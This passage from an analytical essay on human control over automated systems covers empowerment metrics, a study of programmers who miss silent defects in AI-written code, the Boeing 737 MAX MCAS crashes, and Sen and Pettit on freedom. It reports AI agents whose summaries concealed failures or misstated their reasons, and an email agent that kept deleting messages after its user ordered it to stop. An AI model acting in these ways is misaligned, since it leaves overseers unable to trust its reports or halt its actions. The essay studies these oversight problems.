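Now suppose the operator still cannot see the mode before pressing, but the sensors register both the movement and the mode afterwards. The "up" button can produce only "went up, mode off" or "went down, mode on", and the "down" button only "went down, mode off" or "went up, mode on", so an observer can always tell which button the operator pressed. If the operator uses the buttons equally often, each reading has an overall probability of 1/4, but a probability of 1/2 when the operator presses the button that can produce it. Each reading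 contributes 1/2 × 1/2 × log₂ (1/2 ÷ 1/4), or a quarter of a bit, and the four add up to 1 bit.

| When the mode becomes known | Empowerment | Chance of moving in the chosen direction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the press | 1 bit | 100% |
| Never | 0 bits | 50% |
| Only after the press | 1 bit | 50% |

Empowerment is as high when the operator learns the mode only after pressing a button as when they know it beforehand, even though in the first case they could do as well by choosing a button at random. This is because empowerment measures how many effects an observer can distinguish, not whether the operator can bring about a chosen one. Adding a log that records the mode after each press could therefore raise empowerment from its minimum to its maximum without making the operator any better at choosing the direction. The log would not change a score based on the operator's chance of reaching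 their goal.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, analysed related problems in a 1958 paper on channels with side information, meaning knowledge of the channel's current state. He treated the sender as choosing a strategy, a rule for what to send in each state. The operator of this device has four strategies: always press "up", always press "down", press whichever button currently moves the device up, or press whichever moves it down. Only the last two let the operator choose the direction, and both require seeing the mode before pressing.

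A message can be sent through this device equally well whether the sender or the receiver knows the mode, because a receiver who knows it can correct for the swap. But if an operator wanted the device to go up, knowing afterward why it went down doesn't help.

An operator with partial knowledge of the machine's state has partial control over it. If a display shows the mode correctly 90 per cent of the time and the operator trusts it, the device moves in the chosen direction 90 per cent of the time. The channel from the operator's intention to the device's movement then has a capacity of 0.53 bits, the same as with buttons that misfire one time in ten.

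The example is deliberately harsh, because a new coin toss makes what the operator learned from the last press useless. If the mode stayed the same, the operator could press a button, see which way the device moved and correct the mistake. Late information is therefore useful when the operator can reverse the first attempt and has time for a second. The Asiana crew learned that they were flying too slowly when they had very little time left to correct their speed.

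### Code that looks fine

People who supervise AI coding agents face a similar problem. Accepting an agent's work is always the same action, but they get a working program only if the code is sound. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers can tell whether it is.

Each of the 36 participants used an agent for six short Python programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks missed. The researchers told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read, test and edit the code before handing it over.

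The programmers fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded, so a supervisor would have learned very little by asking them whether they were sure.

Few of the failures came from skipping the review. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the study required, but in 23 of those the extra checks were only general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but did not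 realise what the result meant.

Participants did three tasks, saw their results, then did three more. The table shows their progress on the silent defects in each round.

| Share of silent-defect tasks in which participants | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
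| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed the defect | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Participants fixed nearly twice as many defects in the second round but were no more likely to do extra checking. After allowing for differences between tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues found clear improvements in recognising and fixing defects, but those in the earlier steps could have been due to chance. Feedback may therefore have helped people interpret what they saw. It may also have made them suspicious of the experiment, since one participant said the first results suggested there "might be a trap". Programmers at work seldom learn so quickly which defects they have missed.

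Seeing the agent fail may also have made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is weak. If the effect is real, users of a more reliable agent would have fewer reminders to look closely.

The overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, because participants fixed 8 per cent of those in the hardest task and 75 per cent in the easiest. The tasks were also short, and at least one participant tried less hard because the stakes seemed low. Programming skill probably mattered. The six beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable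 difference.

### Logs, explanations and summaries

Developers can try to make an agent's state visible by having it log every step, explain its decisions and summarise the result. This is much easier for an agent than for a valve or an engine. But the programmers in Dissanayake's study already had the complete code in front of them, so access to information does not guarantee that people will find the part that matters.

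The amount of information an agent records can make its state harder for an operator to see. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's records are long and dense, appear quickly and are scattered across different components. A user reading 250 words a minute would need 80 minutes for a 20,000-word log, which could easily be longer than the agent took to do the work.

A summary solves the problem of length but may be inaccurate. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. An imperfect summary can still be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes a serious mistake in five of every 100 tasks and reports four of the five in its summaries. Only one of the other 96 summaries is wrong, so a user who reads one with no reported mistake can lower their estimate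 of the risk from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the agent fails to recognise most of its mistakes and reports only one of the five, four of the other 99 summaries are wrong. The risk is then still about 4 per cent, but the user may have stopped checking for mistakes.

Evidence from outside the agent avoids some of this difficulty. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) count an agent's work as verifiable only if someone can check it against evidence other than the agent's own account. They found that developers had provided more convincing documentation of new ways for agents to act than of ways to verify what agents had done. A coding agent whose work comes with tests and a record of every change may be easier to verify than a more capable agent that clicks through a website.

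Tests help only if they cover the requirement that the agent got wrong, and the silent defects in Dissanayake's study all passed the automatic checks. Independent evidence also has to reach the user before the agent acts, or while the user can still reverse the action. Zhu and Cai warn that an available takeover button does not prove effective control, and even a user who sees the problem in time depends on what happens after they press it.

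## Overrides that act late or too weakly

An operator can see a problem in time, choose the right response and carry it out correctly, and still fail because the override does not work well enough. Opening the tank's valve might do nothing for several minutes if the cooling water has to travel down a long pipe. The computer might return to automatic mode after 30 seconds and move the valve back to half open. Or the handle might normally turn easily but stick when an overheating tank raises the pressure on the valve. In each case the operator still has the handle, and a routine inspection would find that it works.

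Override latency is the delay between a command and its effect on the outcome. It explains the problem only in the long pipe example. The fault is different if a machine acts again after the operator has corrected it, or if a manual control is too weak when the operator needs it.

### How empowerment treats a delay

Suppose an operator presses one of two buttons at each of 10 steps, and the sensors record a different result for each button. If every press takes effect at once, the operator can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different records, so empowerment is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Now suppose every press takes seven steps to work. The presses at steps 1, 2 and 3 take effect at steps 8, 9 and 10, but the results of the other seven come after the last reading. The operator can produce only 2³, or 8, different records, and empowerment falls to 3 bits. In general, with k distinguishable actions at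 each step, a horizon of n steps and a delay of d steps,

empowerment = (n − d) × log₂ k

as long as d is less than n. If the delay is as long as the horizon or longer, empowerment is zero.

With a longer horizon, the delay can have almost no effect on the score. Over 100 steps, it reduces empowerment only from 100 bits to 93. The score also returns to 10 bits if an analyst counts the original 10 presses but keeps reading the sensors until step 17. If the tank overheats at step 10, most of the effects counted in either score come too late to save it. Empowerment therefore reflects the delay properly only if its horizon ends when the harm becomes irreversible. Using that deadline partly answers Turner and colleagues' complaint that the number of steps is arbitrary. But the deadline differs between emergencies, so a console would need a separate score for each.

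Even with the right horizon, the score can be too high. All 3 bits come from presses in the first three steps. An operator who needs four steps to notice and diagnose the problem will make those presses without knowing anything is wrong. Without the delay, the same operator would have six steps left to act.

Empowerment can also miss a machine undoing what the operator did. Suppose every press works immediately, but the machine cancels it one step later. Sensors that record every step register all 10 presses, for a score of 10 bits. If the analyst looks only at the final state, just the last press shows, and the score is 1 bit. The second score would be more useful to an operator who needs a correction to last, but the definition of empowerment doesn't require an analyst to choose it.

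### MCAS and the controls that could stop it

Pilots in two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes had controls that acted late and too weakly. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

Pilots raise or lower an airliner's nose with two sets of surfaces at the tail. The control column moves the elevators. Pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser, a larger surface, so that the aircraft holds its path without anyone pushing or pulling on the column. In a badly trimmed aircraft, the pilot may have to pull hard just to fly level.

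The MAX's new engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor measured too high an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On both accident flights that sensor gave a false high reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have.

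Pilots had several ways to resist it.

| Control | What it did | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Moved the elevators to raise the nose | Did not stop MCAS |
| Electric trim switches, under the pilot's thumb | Stopped or reversed the stabiliser's movement | MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot released them |
| Cutout switches, between the seats | Disconnected the stabiliser's motor | Disabled the electric trim switches as well |
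| Hand wheel | Moved the stabiliser by cable | Was slow, and hard to turn at high speed |
| Flaps | Kept MCAS inactive while extended | Helped only as long as they stayed out |

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew encountered the same fault and landed safely. They countered several MCAS movements with electric trim before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost immediately and disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

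The crew of flight 610 also countered MCAS with electric trim, but never used the cutout switches. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, and then retracted them. Extending the flaps was an effective override, but the crew apparently did not know this, since Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew responded each time, but did not fully counter the last few movements.

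The more often a pilot has to use even a reliable override, the less likely it is to work every time. If a pilot has a 98 per cent chance of fully countering each movement, and the attempts are independent, the chance of countering 20 in a row is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. At 95 per cent per attempt, it falls to about 36 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and a tired or distracted pilot would probably get worse as the flight went on.

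### The response Boeing expected

Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS acting when it should not as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would respond well. According to the NTSB, Boeing expected them to recognise the resulting movement readily, counter it with the normal controls and without exceptional skill or strength, trim away any heavy forces immediately, and follow memorised procedures.

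The hazard rating affected the design. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes that a hazard rated "major" did not require backup features such as a second sensor. Boeing therefore used the pilots' supposed ability to intervene as a reason not to make the machine more reliable.

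Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an MCAS failure as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the motor keeps driving the stabiliser in one direction, and respond within four seconds. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supported that figure. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities, found no studies to back up the guidance and added that pilots in real accidents may take much longer to respond.

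Boeing had some evidence of this as early as 2012. In a simulator, one of its test pilots reacted in about four seconds with a colleague's help. Another took more than 10 seconds to reach the cutout switches and called the result "catastrophic". Two pilots are too few to establish a typical response time, and the test involved a tight turn and an earlier version of MCAS. In 2016, however, Boeing made MCAS active at lower speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so a slow response could leave the aircraft much further out of trim.

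Boeing's later simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure behind it. Test pilots felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn. On the real flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift. It also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The conditions for warnings about both disagreements were met, and the Ethiopian crew also received a general caution alert.

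These alerts required different responses. A pilot who feels the stick shaker should push the nose down, but MCAS was already doing that. Pilots with unreliable airspeed readings should set a particular nose angle and engine power. Only the runaway stabiliser procedure included using the cutout switches, and MCAS may not have looked much like a runaway because it stopped whenever a pilot trimmed. The NTSB cited research showing that competing alerts can overload people and narrow their attention, and concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered this effect.

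### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin explaining that the stabiliser might start moving again five seconds after a pilot stopped trimming, and that the cutout switches would prevent this. The Ethiopian crew therefore had information that the Lion Air crew lacked, although their controls were much the same.

The captain's angle-of-attack reading became false seconds after takeoff. He engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, and it stayed on for 33 seconds. MCAS became active after the autopilot disconnected and the crew retracted the flaps. The stabiliser started at 4.6 units, on a scale where lower numbers mean the stabiliser pushes the nose further down. The table draws on *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA, and SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route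 south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, which summarises the Ethiopian final report.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| About 05:40:00 | MCAS acts for 9 seconds; the captain pulls hard on the column and trims up for about 2 seconds | About 2.1 units |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again | 0.4 |
| Over the next 15 seconds or so | The captain trims up for 9 seconds; the crew use the cutout switches | 2.3 |
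| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands a third movement, but the motor is disconnected | 2.3 |
| Next two and a half minutes | Both pilots hold the column back while the aircraft speeds up | 2.1 |
| Shortly before 05:43:21 | The motor is live again; the crew make two brief trim-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts for 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| About 05:43:44 | The recording ends with the nose 40 degrees down | About 1 |

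According to the voice recorder transcript reported in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the cutout came at 05:40:37, which The Seattle Times calculated was about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. The switches prevented the third MCAS command from taking effect, but they left the stabiliser in a bad position. The captain had to keep pulling with a force of about 80 pounds (36 kilograms) to stay roughly level, and the hand wheel was the only way left to correct the trim.

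Boeing calculated that turning the trim wheel would have taken 42 to 53 pounds of force, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. Correcting the 2.5 degrees of mistrim would have taken 40 turns, or 40 seconds of hard work at one turn a second, while the other pilot held up the nose. Ethiopian investigators concluded that correcting the trim by hand would have required too much force and time.

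The wheel was hard to turn partly because the aircraft was flying so fast. The engines remained at takeoff power, and the speed passed the 340-knot limit. The pilots were also pulling on the column to keep the aircraft level, which put extra load on the stabiliser and made the wheel even harder to turn. The manual control therefore became less useful as the emergency got worse.

Cutting off the motor disabled MCAS but also took away the crew's powerful electric trim. The solution was to correct the trim electrically before cutting off the motor. The captain's 9-second input had moved the stabiliser up by 1.9 units. At that rate, about 11 more seconds would have brought it back to 4.6, and MCAS could not have acted while he held the switch. Boeing's checklist mentioned that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the forces before cutting out the motor, but this advice came at the bottom,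 according to *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* (Baker and Gates, 2019).

### Fewer ways to switch off the automation

Unlike the tank's operator, who kept every old control, MAX pilots lost one. On the previous model, the 737 NG, one cutout switch could disable the pilots' electric trim and the other could disable automatic trim. Baker and Gates found from flight manuals that either switch on the MAX disabled both, so pilots could no longer turn off automatic trim and still use their thumb switches to trim the plane.

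The 737 NG and the 737 MAX both had two switches, so counting switches would not reveal the difference in control. The four possible settings had four different results on the NG but only two on the MAX. If the sensors could distinguish these results, the pilots' empowerment over the trim system would fall from 2 bits on the NG to 1 bit on the MAX.

MAX pilots also could not stop MCAS by pulling back the control column, although HeraldNet reported that doing so on earlier 737s switched off key automatic features. Boeing had built a version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker that pilots could deactivate this way. That version compared two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, so Boeing already knew how to design a system that was easier to override.

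Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, had "no doubt" that the old switches would have saved the Ethiopian flight, because Boeing could have told pilots to disable only the automatic trim. Boeing replied that pilots were always supposed to use both switches. An American Airlines captain and a veteran 737 test pilot told Baker and Gates that they knew of no procedure for using just one. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, thought a choice between switches might only confuse a crew in a life-threatening emergency.

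The old arrangement gave pilots an extra formal option, but they could hardly have relied on it without new instructions and practice. Lemme's argument is strongest for the four months between the crashes, when Boeing was writing new instructions anyway. It is still uncertain whether the crew would then have recovered, because they would have had to choose the correct switch while dealing with several alerts at once.

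The MAX accidents only partly fit the pattern of options growing while control shrinks, because pilots had lost some ways of stopping automatic trim. A measure such as empowerment could have detected that loss, but it would have missed how hard the remaining ways were to use.

### Who could have recovered the aircraft?

In their final report, published in December 2022, the Ethiopian investigators blamed the crash on repeated MCAS movements and what they called an "unrecoverable activation system". The NTSB, which took part in the investigation because the aircraft was built in the United States, agreed that MCAS had started the emergency. But in a response quoted by SKYbrary, it said that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have allowed a recovery. It counted the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor management of engine thrust among the causes.

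The BEA accepted the Ethiopian findings about MCAS but thought the crew's actions had also contributed, especially before MCAS first acted. The crew had not followed the procedures for the stick shaker or unreliable airspeed, and had left the engines at takeoff power. The BEA held that excessive speed and insufficient trim together made the forces on the column and hand wheel unmanageable. On this account, the controls were strong enough at first and became too weak because of how the pilots flew.

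These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people's abilities. An ideal pilot, who knew what was wrong and made no mistakes, could have reduced thrust, held the trim switch for another 11 seconds and then cut out the motor. The NTSB's claim is very plausible for such a pilot. The aircraft would also count as recoverable under POWER, which assumes the best possible policy.

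There is less evidence about how a typical trained pilot would respond. Three crews faced a false sensor reading and repeated MCAS movements, and one landed safely. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the circumstances differed because only the Ethiopian crew had seen Boeing's bulletin. Crews who later flew a Boeing simulator for the investigation felt it was instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed, but unlike the Ethiopian pilots, they presumably knew in advance what they would face.

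The captain had 8,122 flight hours but only 103 on the MAX, and the first officer had 361 hours in total. Their training on the differences between the NG and the MAX had not covered MCAS. The airline had distributed the bulletin through an electronic document system that, according to the BEA, could not show whether crews had understood it. The BEA also thought the first officer was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started, and that the effort of holding the column had probably impaired both pilots' thinking. Recovery was much less likely for this crew than the list of controls suggests, though not necessarily impossible, since they did find the cutout switches.

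How much control the pilots could use also changed during the flight. Before MCAS first acted, recovery required fairly ordinary flying. By the time they used the cutout switches, it required an unusual sequence of actions. After the last MCAS movement, pulling with up to 110 pounds of force did not bring the nose up, and the recording ended 23 seconds later.

An airline choosing a crew needs to know about those particular pilots, but a manufacturer has to design for the whole range of trained pilots who will fly its aircraft. The abilities of an ideal pilot are therefore a poor basis for a safety rating. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column. These changes would have helped all three kinds of pilot.

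### An AI agent that would not stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on a computer in her home. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation and lost her instruction.

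Yue was following the agent on her phone when it began deleting messages. Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. She told the agent "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. It kept issuing commands, including one meant to continue until everything old was gone. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote, so she ran to the computer and, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, ended all of its processes.

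Yue noticed the problem, understood it and knew what she wanted to happen. Her stop message was quick to send but did not stop the agent in time. Ending the processes worked, but she had to reach the computer first. A hypothetical agent that deletes 100 messages a minute would delete 300 during a three-minute delay.

The case rests on Yue's own account and screenshots, and it cannot show how often agents ignore such commands. The screenshots also do not establish whether the agent received her messages late or received them and carried on. A faster connection would fix only the delay. The consequences may also have been limited, since the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, and people can often restore messages from the trash. Still, the only override Yue had with her was typing "stop" into the conversation, which was plainly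 weaker than shutting down the program.

### When stopping costs too much

Some overrides work immediately and completely, but people who depend on the machine hesitate to use them. Suppose an AI system schedules a hospital's operations and its supervisor suspects a dangerous fault. Stopping the system would cost £1 million in cancelled operations, and leaving a real fault alone would cost £20 million. If stopping prevents all of that harm, it is worthwhile on average when the chance of a real fault is above 5 per cent.

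Some years later the staff who could schedule operations by hand have left, and stopping would cost £10 million. The supervisor should now wait until the chance of a fault is above 50 per cent. Gathering stronger evidence takes time, so a higher cost of stopping can delay an intervention just as a slow control does, even though the stop button works as before.

A supervisor who decides that stopping the service would be too disruptive has still made a choice, possibly the right one, but they cannot keep the service running without the fault. The Ethiopian pilots had a similar problem because the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled their electric trim. A hospital can make stopping less disruptive by keeping a backup schedule and staff who know how to use it, or it can ask the developer for a way to turn off only the faulty function.

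## Whether control through a machine counts as the operator's own

Most people who automate a task care about the result, not who works the controls. If the tank's automatic mode delivers the chosen temperature more often than a person turning the valve does, the operator has gained power over the temperature. On this view, hands-on control is only a means to the result, and an operator who loses it loses nothing of value as long as the machine does what the operator wants.

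The objection is serious, and the definition of exercisable control partly supports it, because the definition doesn't require operators to do the work themselves. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about a similar case, in which one person gets what they want through another person's actions.

### Freedom without holding the levers

Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, describes two ways people's preferences can take effect. People have direct control when their own actions produce the result, and indirect power when someone else produces the result they would choose. An attorney or a loyal friend can give a person this indirect power, as can a doctor who chooses the treatment an unconscious accident victim would have wanted.

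The doctor has to follow the patient's wishes, not their interests. Suppose the patient was known to refuse medicines developed through cruel experiments on animals. A doctor who withholds such a medicine respects the patient's freedom, even while believing it would have helped. By the same test, an automatic system that does whatever its designers consider safest may protect operators well without giving them any more power.

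Sen had made the point earlier, in a 1983 paper on liberty that the philosopher Philip Pettit quotes in *Capability and Freedom* (2001): "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate." Sen's example was the police, who exercise the control but serve the liberty of people who do not want to be mugged.

Getting what one wants by luck does not count as power on this account. A believer may live in a state that enforces the believer's own religion, but the state would have enforced it whatever the believer wanted. Sen thinks the believer still has some freedom in being able to live as they like, but the believer has not brought anything about. Similarly, an operator who wants the tank at 60 degrees is only lucky if the machine holds it at 60 whatever anyone asks.

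In his 1987 lecture *Freedom of Choice*, Sen argued that choosing can be valuable in itself, and that doing something differs from choosing to do it. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the first could have eaten. Foster gives the example of a graduate who becomes a teacher because an official picked the job for her. Even if she would have picked it herself, the fact that the official did so may change how we judge the outcome.

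These arguments are persuasive for careers and religious fasts, but much less so for cooling valves, since few operators would feel deprived because a motor turned the handle. If hands-on control matters in a control room, it is mainly because the motor can stop doing what the operator wants.

### Pettit's condition

For Pettit, freedom requires people's preference to be decisive, meaning that they get a result because they prefer it. He agrees with Sen that they do not have to do everything themselves.

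The first condition is that the preference must decide the outcome whatever its content. Someone who gets A when they want A, but would not get B if they wanted B, is not free to choose between them. Otherwise prisoners could make themselves free by learning to like prison. The tank's automatic mode fails this test when the operator wants full flow, because the computer never opens the valve more than halfway. The operator then has to go back to the handle.

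Claude Code has a similar limit. The automated check in its auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did, and Anthropic designed it never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. Users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Their preference decides the outcome for every action only because they can still act without the check.

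Pettit's second test is that getting what one prefers must not depend on anyone's favour. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who, on a whim, spends a fortune on his poor subjects. They get food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment at the best foreign hospitals, and they may refuse any of it. They have whatever they choose, but only while the ruler feels generous, and they may have to flatter him and his family to keep him so. Pettit concludes that the subjects are much better off but do not have the freedom that Sen's theory should demand.

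This does not mean free people must watch over everything done for them. Pettit also describes virtual control, in which people leave an arrangement alone because it gives them what they want, but would change it if it did not. Pettit's later chapter *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* treats the distinction between active and virtual control as separate from Sen's distinction between direct and indirect control.

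Virtual control describes well what a supervisor has while a machine is running well, but it requires the supervisor to notice when the machine stops doing what they want, work out why, and be able to change it in time. The testers who approved dangerous commands without noticing them did not have virtual control over the agent. Without some ability to correct the machine, what the operator wants doesn't affect what it does next, which weakens the objection that hands-on control is dispensable when the machine does what the operator wants.

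### Does dependence cancel the freedom?

Pettit presented his argument as a defence of Sen, but Sen took it as a criticism and replied with three versions of a case in which a disabled woman cannot leave her house without help.

| Her situation | Can she go out when she likes? | Sen's capability view | Pettit's republican view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps her | No | Unfree | Unfree |
| A social security scheme or volunteers always help her | Yes | Free | Unfree |
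| Paid servants help her and have to obey | Yes | Free | Free |

Sen accepts that the republican view, which defines freedom as not being at anyone's mercy, captures a real difference between the second and third situations. But a theory that treats the first two alike implies that social services make no difference to a disabled person's freedom, which he finds unacceptable. He answers that freedom has several aspects and that a theory of justice can take each into account.

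Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, tries to narrow the gap by pointing out that a person's self-respect may suffer if they have to rely on volunteers. Sen counts self-respect among the things that matter, so his approach can then distinguish the second situation from the third without using Pettit's ideas.

O'Shea's *Civic Republican Disability Justice* describes another approach, from the political philosopher Matthew Kramer, who measures freedom by the combinations of things a person can do. Someone who must grovel to avoid punishment cannot both stand up for themselves and go unpunished, so they are less free even if nobody has interfered yet. Republicans reply that a lenient master may let them do both, and Kramer would then have to call them free, although the master could change his mind tomorrow.

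O'Shea, who is sympathetic to the republican view, doubts that independence should always come first. He imagines new reporting rules that leave support workers slightly less able to impose decisions on disabled people but much less effective at helping them. A rule that made pilots fly every approach by hand to keep them independent of the autopilot could go wrong in the same way.

Pettit's worry about goodwill that can be withdrawn applies to the people who supply and update a valve computer, but not directly to the computer, which has no goodwill. It could also apply to an AI agent that pursues its own aims. The worry matters more when it is harder for the operator to leave. O'Shea measures dependence on a relationship by the cost, risk and difficulty of leaving it. Stopping the hospital's scheduling system would once have cost £1 million and later £10 million, so by cost alone the hospital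 had become ten times as dependent, even though the system worked just as well as before.

Sen's answer suits operators better than choosing between the two theories. An operator who gets good results through a cooperative machine has real power over those results that an operator without the machine lacks. But the quality of the results does not show whether the operator would keep that power if the machine failed.

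### What accident rates can show

The objection also has an empirical form. Much of the evidence that automation weakens control comes from disasters, and accident reports cover only failures. Investigators spent years on Asiana flight 214 and the two 737 MAX crashes, but nobody investigates a flight on which the autopilot kept a tired crew on course. Since the 1970s, airline cockpits have become much more automated, and a passenger's risk of dying on a flight has fallen to well under a tenth of its earlier level.

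That record is strong evidence that automated airliners are not, on the whole, more dangerous than the aircraft they replaced. It cannot show how much of the improvement came from automation, because engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and crew training improved over the same decades. "Automation" also covers devices with opposite effects on the pilot's job. A system that warns of high ground ahead leaves the flying to the pilots and makes their manual control more useful, while an autothrottle takes over part of the flying.

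To separate these effects, researchers would need to know at least how much pilots fly by hand, and for a long time the US regulator, the FAA, did not know this. Gan and Gan recount that in 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying, citing an increase in manual handling errors. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

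An accident rate can also fall while crews become worse at taking over. Suppose, with invented figures, that crews flying by hand crash 40 times in ten million flights. Automation cuts crashes on ordinary flights to 5, but it fails on 20 other flights. Well-practised crews would crash on 2 of those 20, for a total of 7 crashes. Crews who are out of practice crash on 6, for a total of 11. That is still far fewer than 40, but a failure of the automation is three times as likely to end in a crash as it would be with practised crews. The lower overall rate justifies having the automation, but it doesn't show whether the airline was right to let the practice lapse.

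Selection also works in the other direction, because accident statistics leave out flights on which either the crew or the machine corrected the other's error in time. The pilots who reported mode surprises to Sarter and Woods had all landed safely. A fair count would include both kinds of rescue.

### How often the machine has to fail

Gan and Gan's illustrative detection rates make it possible to test the objection with numbers. With the weak checker, staff caught 86.8 per cent of errors while it worked and 75.0 per cent when it first failed; with the strong one, the rates were 99.3 and 21.5 per cent. If the checker is unavailable for a share u of the time, and errors arrive at a steady rate, the average share caught is

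(1 − u) × share caught with the checker + u × share caught without it

The strong checker gains 12.5 percentage points while it works and loses 53.5 when it fails. The two averages are equal when the failure rate, u, satisfies 12.5 × (1 − u) = 53.5 × u, which gives u = 12.5 / 66, or about 19 per cent.

| Share of time the checker is unavailable | Errors caught, weak checker | Errors caught, strong checker |
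|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 85.6% | 91.5% |
| 19% | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| 30% | 83.3% | 76.0% |

A checker that was down a fifth of the time would be a poor product, so these figures strongly support the objection. The calculation slightly understates the strong checker's performance, because it applies the detection rate at the start of a failure to the whole failure, although staff in the model begin to recover at once. But it also holds the staff's expertise fixed as u changes. An organisation that expected fewer failures would probably maintain less expertise, so its staff might catch even fewer errors during a failure.

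At 1 per cent, then, the strong checker improves the average by nearly 12 percentage points, even though the fallback has collapsed.

### When the average is the wrong standard

For a retailer checking product descriptions, average performance matters most. There are many similar decisions, each mistake does little harm, and the retailer can correct it later. Catching more errors on most days easily makes up for a few bad days.

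This reasoning fails if errors do more harm, or become more common, when the machine is down. Suppose the checker is unavailable 5 per cent of the time. If errors are equally common and equally harmful throughout, the strong checker is clearly better. But if errors do more than about 4.4 times as much harm per hour during a failure, the weak checker prevents a larger share of the total harm. Errors twice as common and two and a half times as harmful would exceed that threshold. At 1 per cent unavailability the threshold is about 23 times, which could still be exceeded if an error during a failure could make a tank explode while an error at other times caused only a misprint.

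Failures often coincide with danger. In Gan and Gan's example, a software change both disables the checker and introduces new errors. An automated car prompts its driver to take over when it meets a situation it cannot handle, so the driver gets the harder part of the driving. On the 737 MAX, one false sensor reading both triggered MCAS and set off conflicting alerts for the pilots.

An analyst could keep the average and weight every case by its harm, but only with an estimate of how often rare failures happen. An organisation's own history seldom provides one. Gan and Gan point out that an analyst can set a minimum detection rate during failures without that estimate. When nobody can reverse the harm, it seems reasonable to give something up to avoid relying on a guess.

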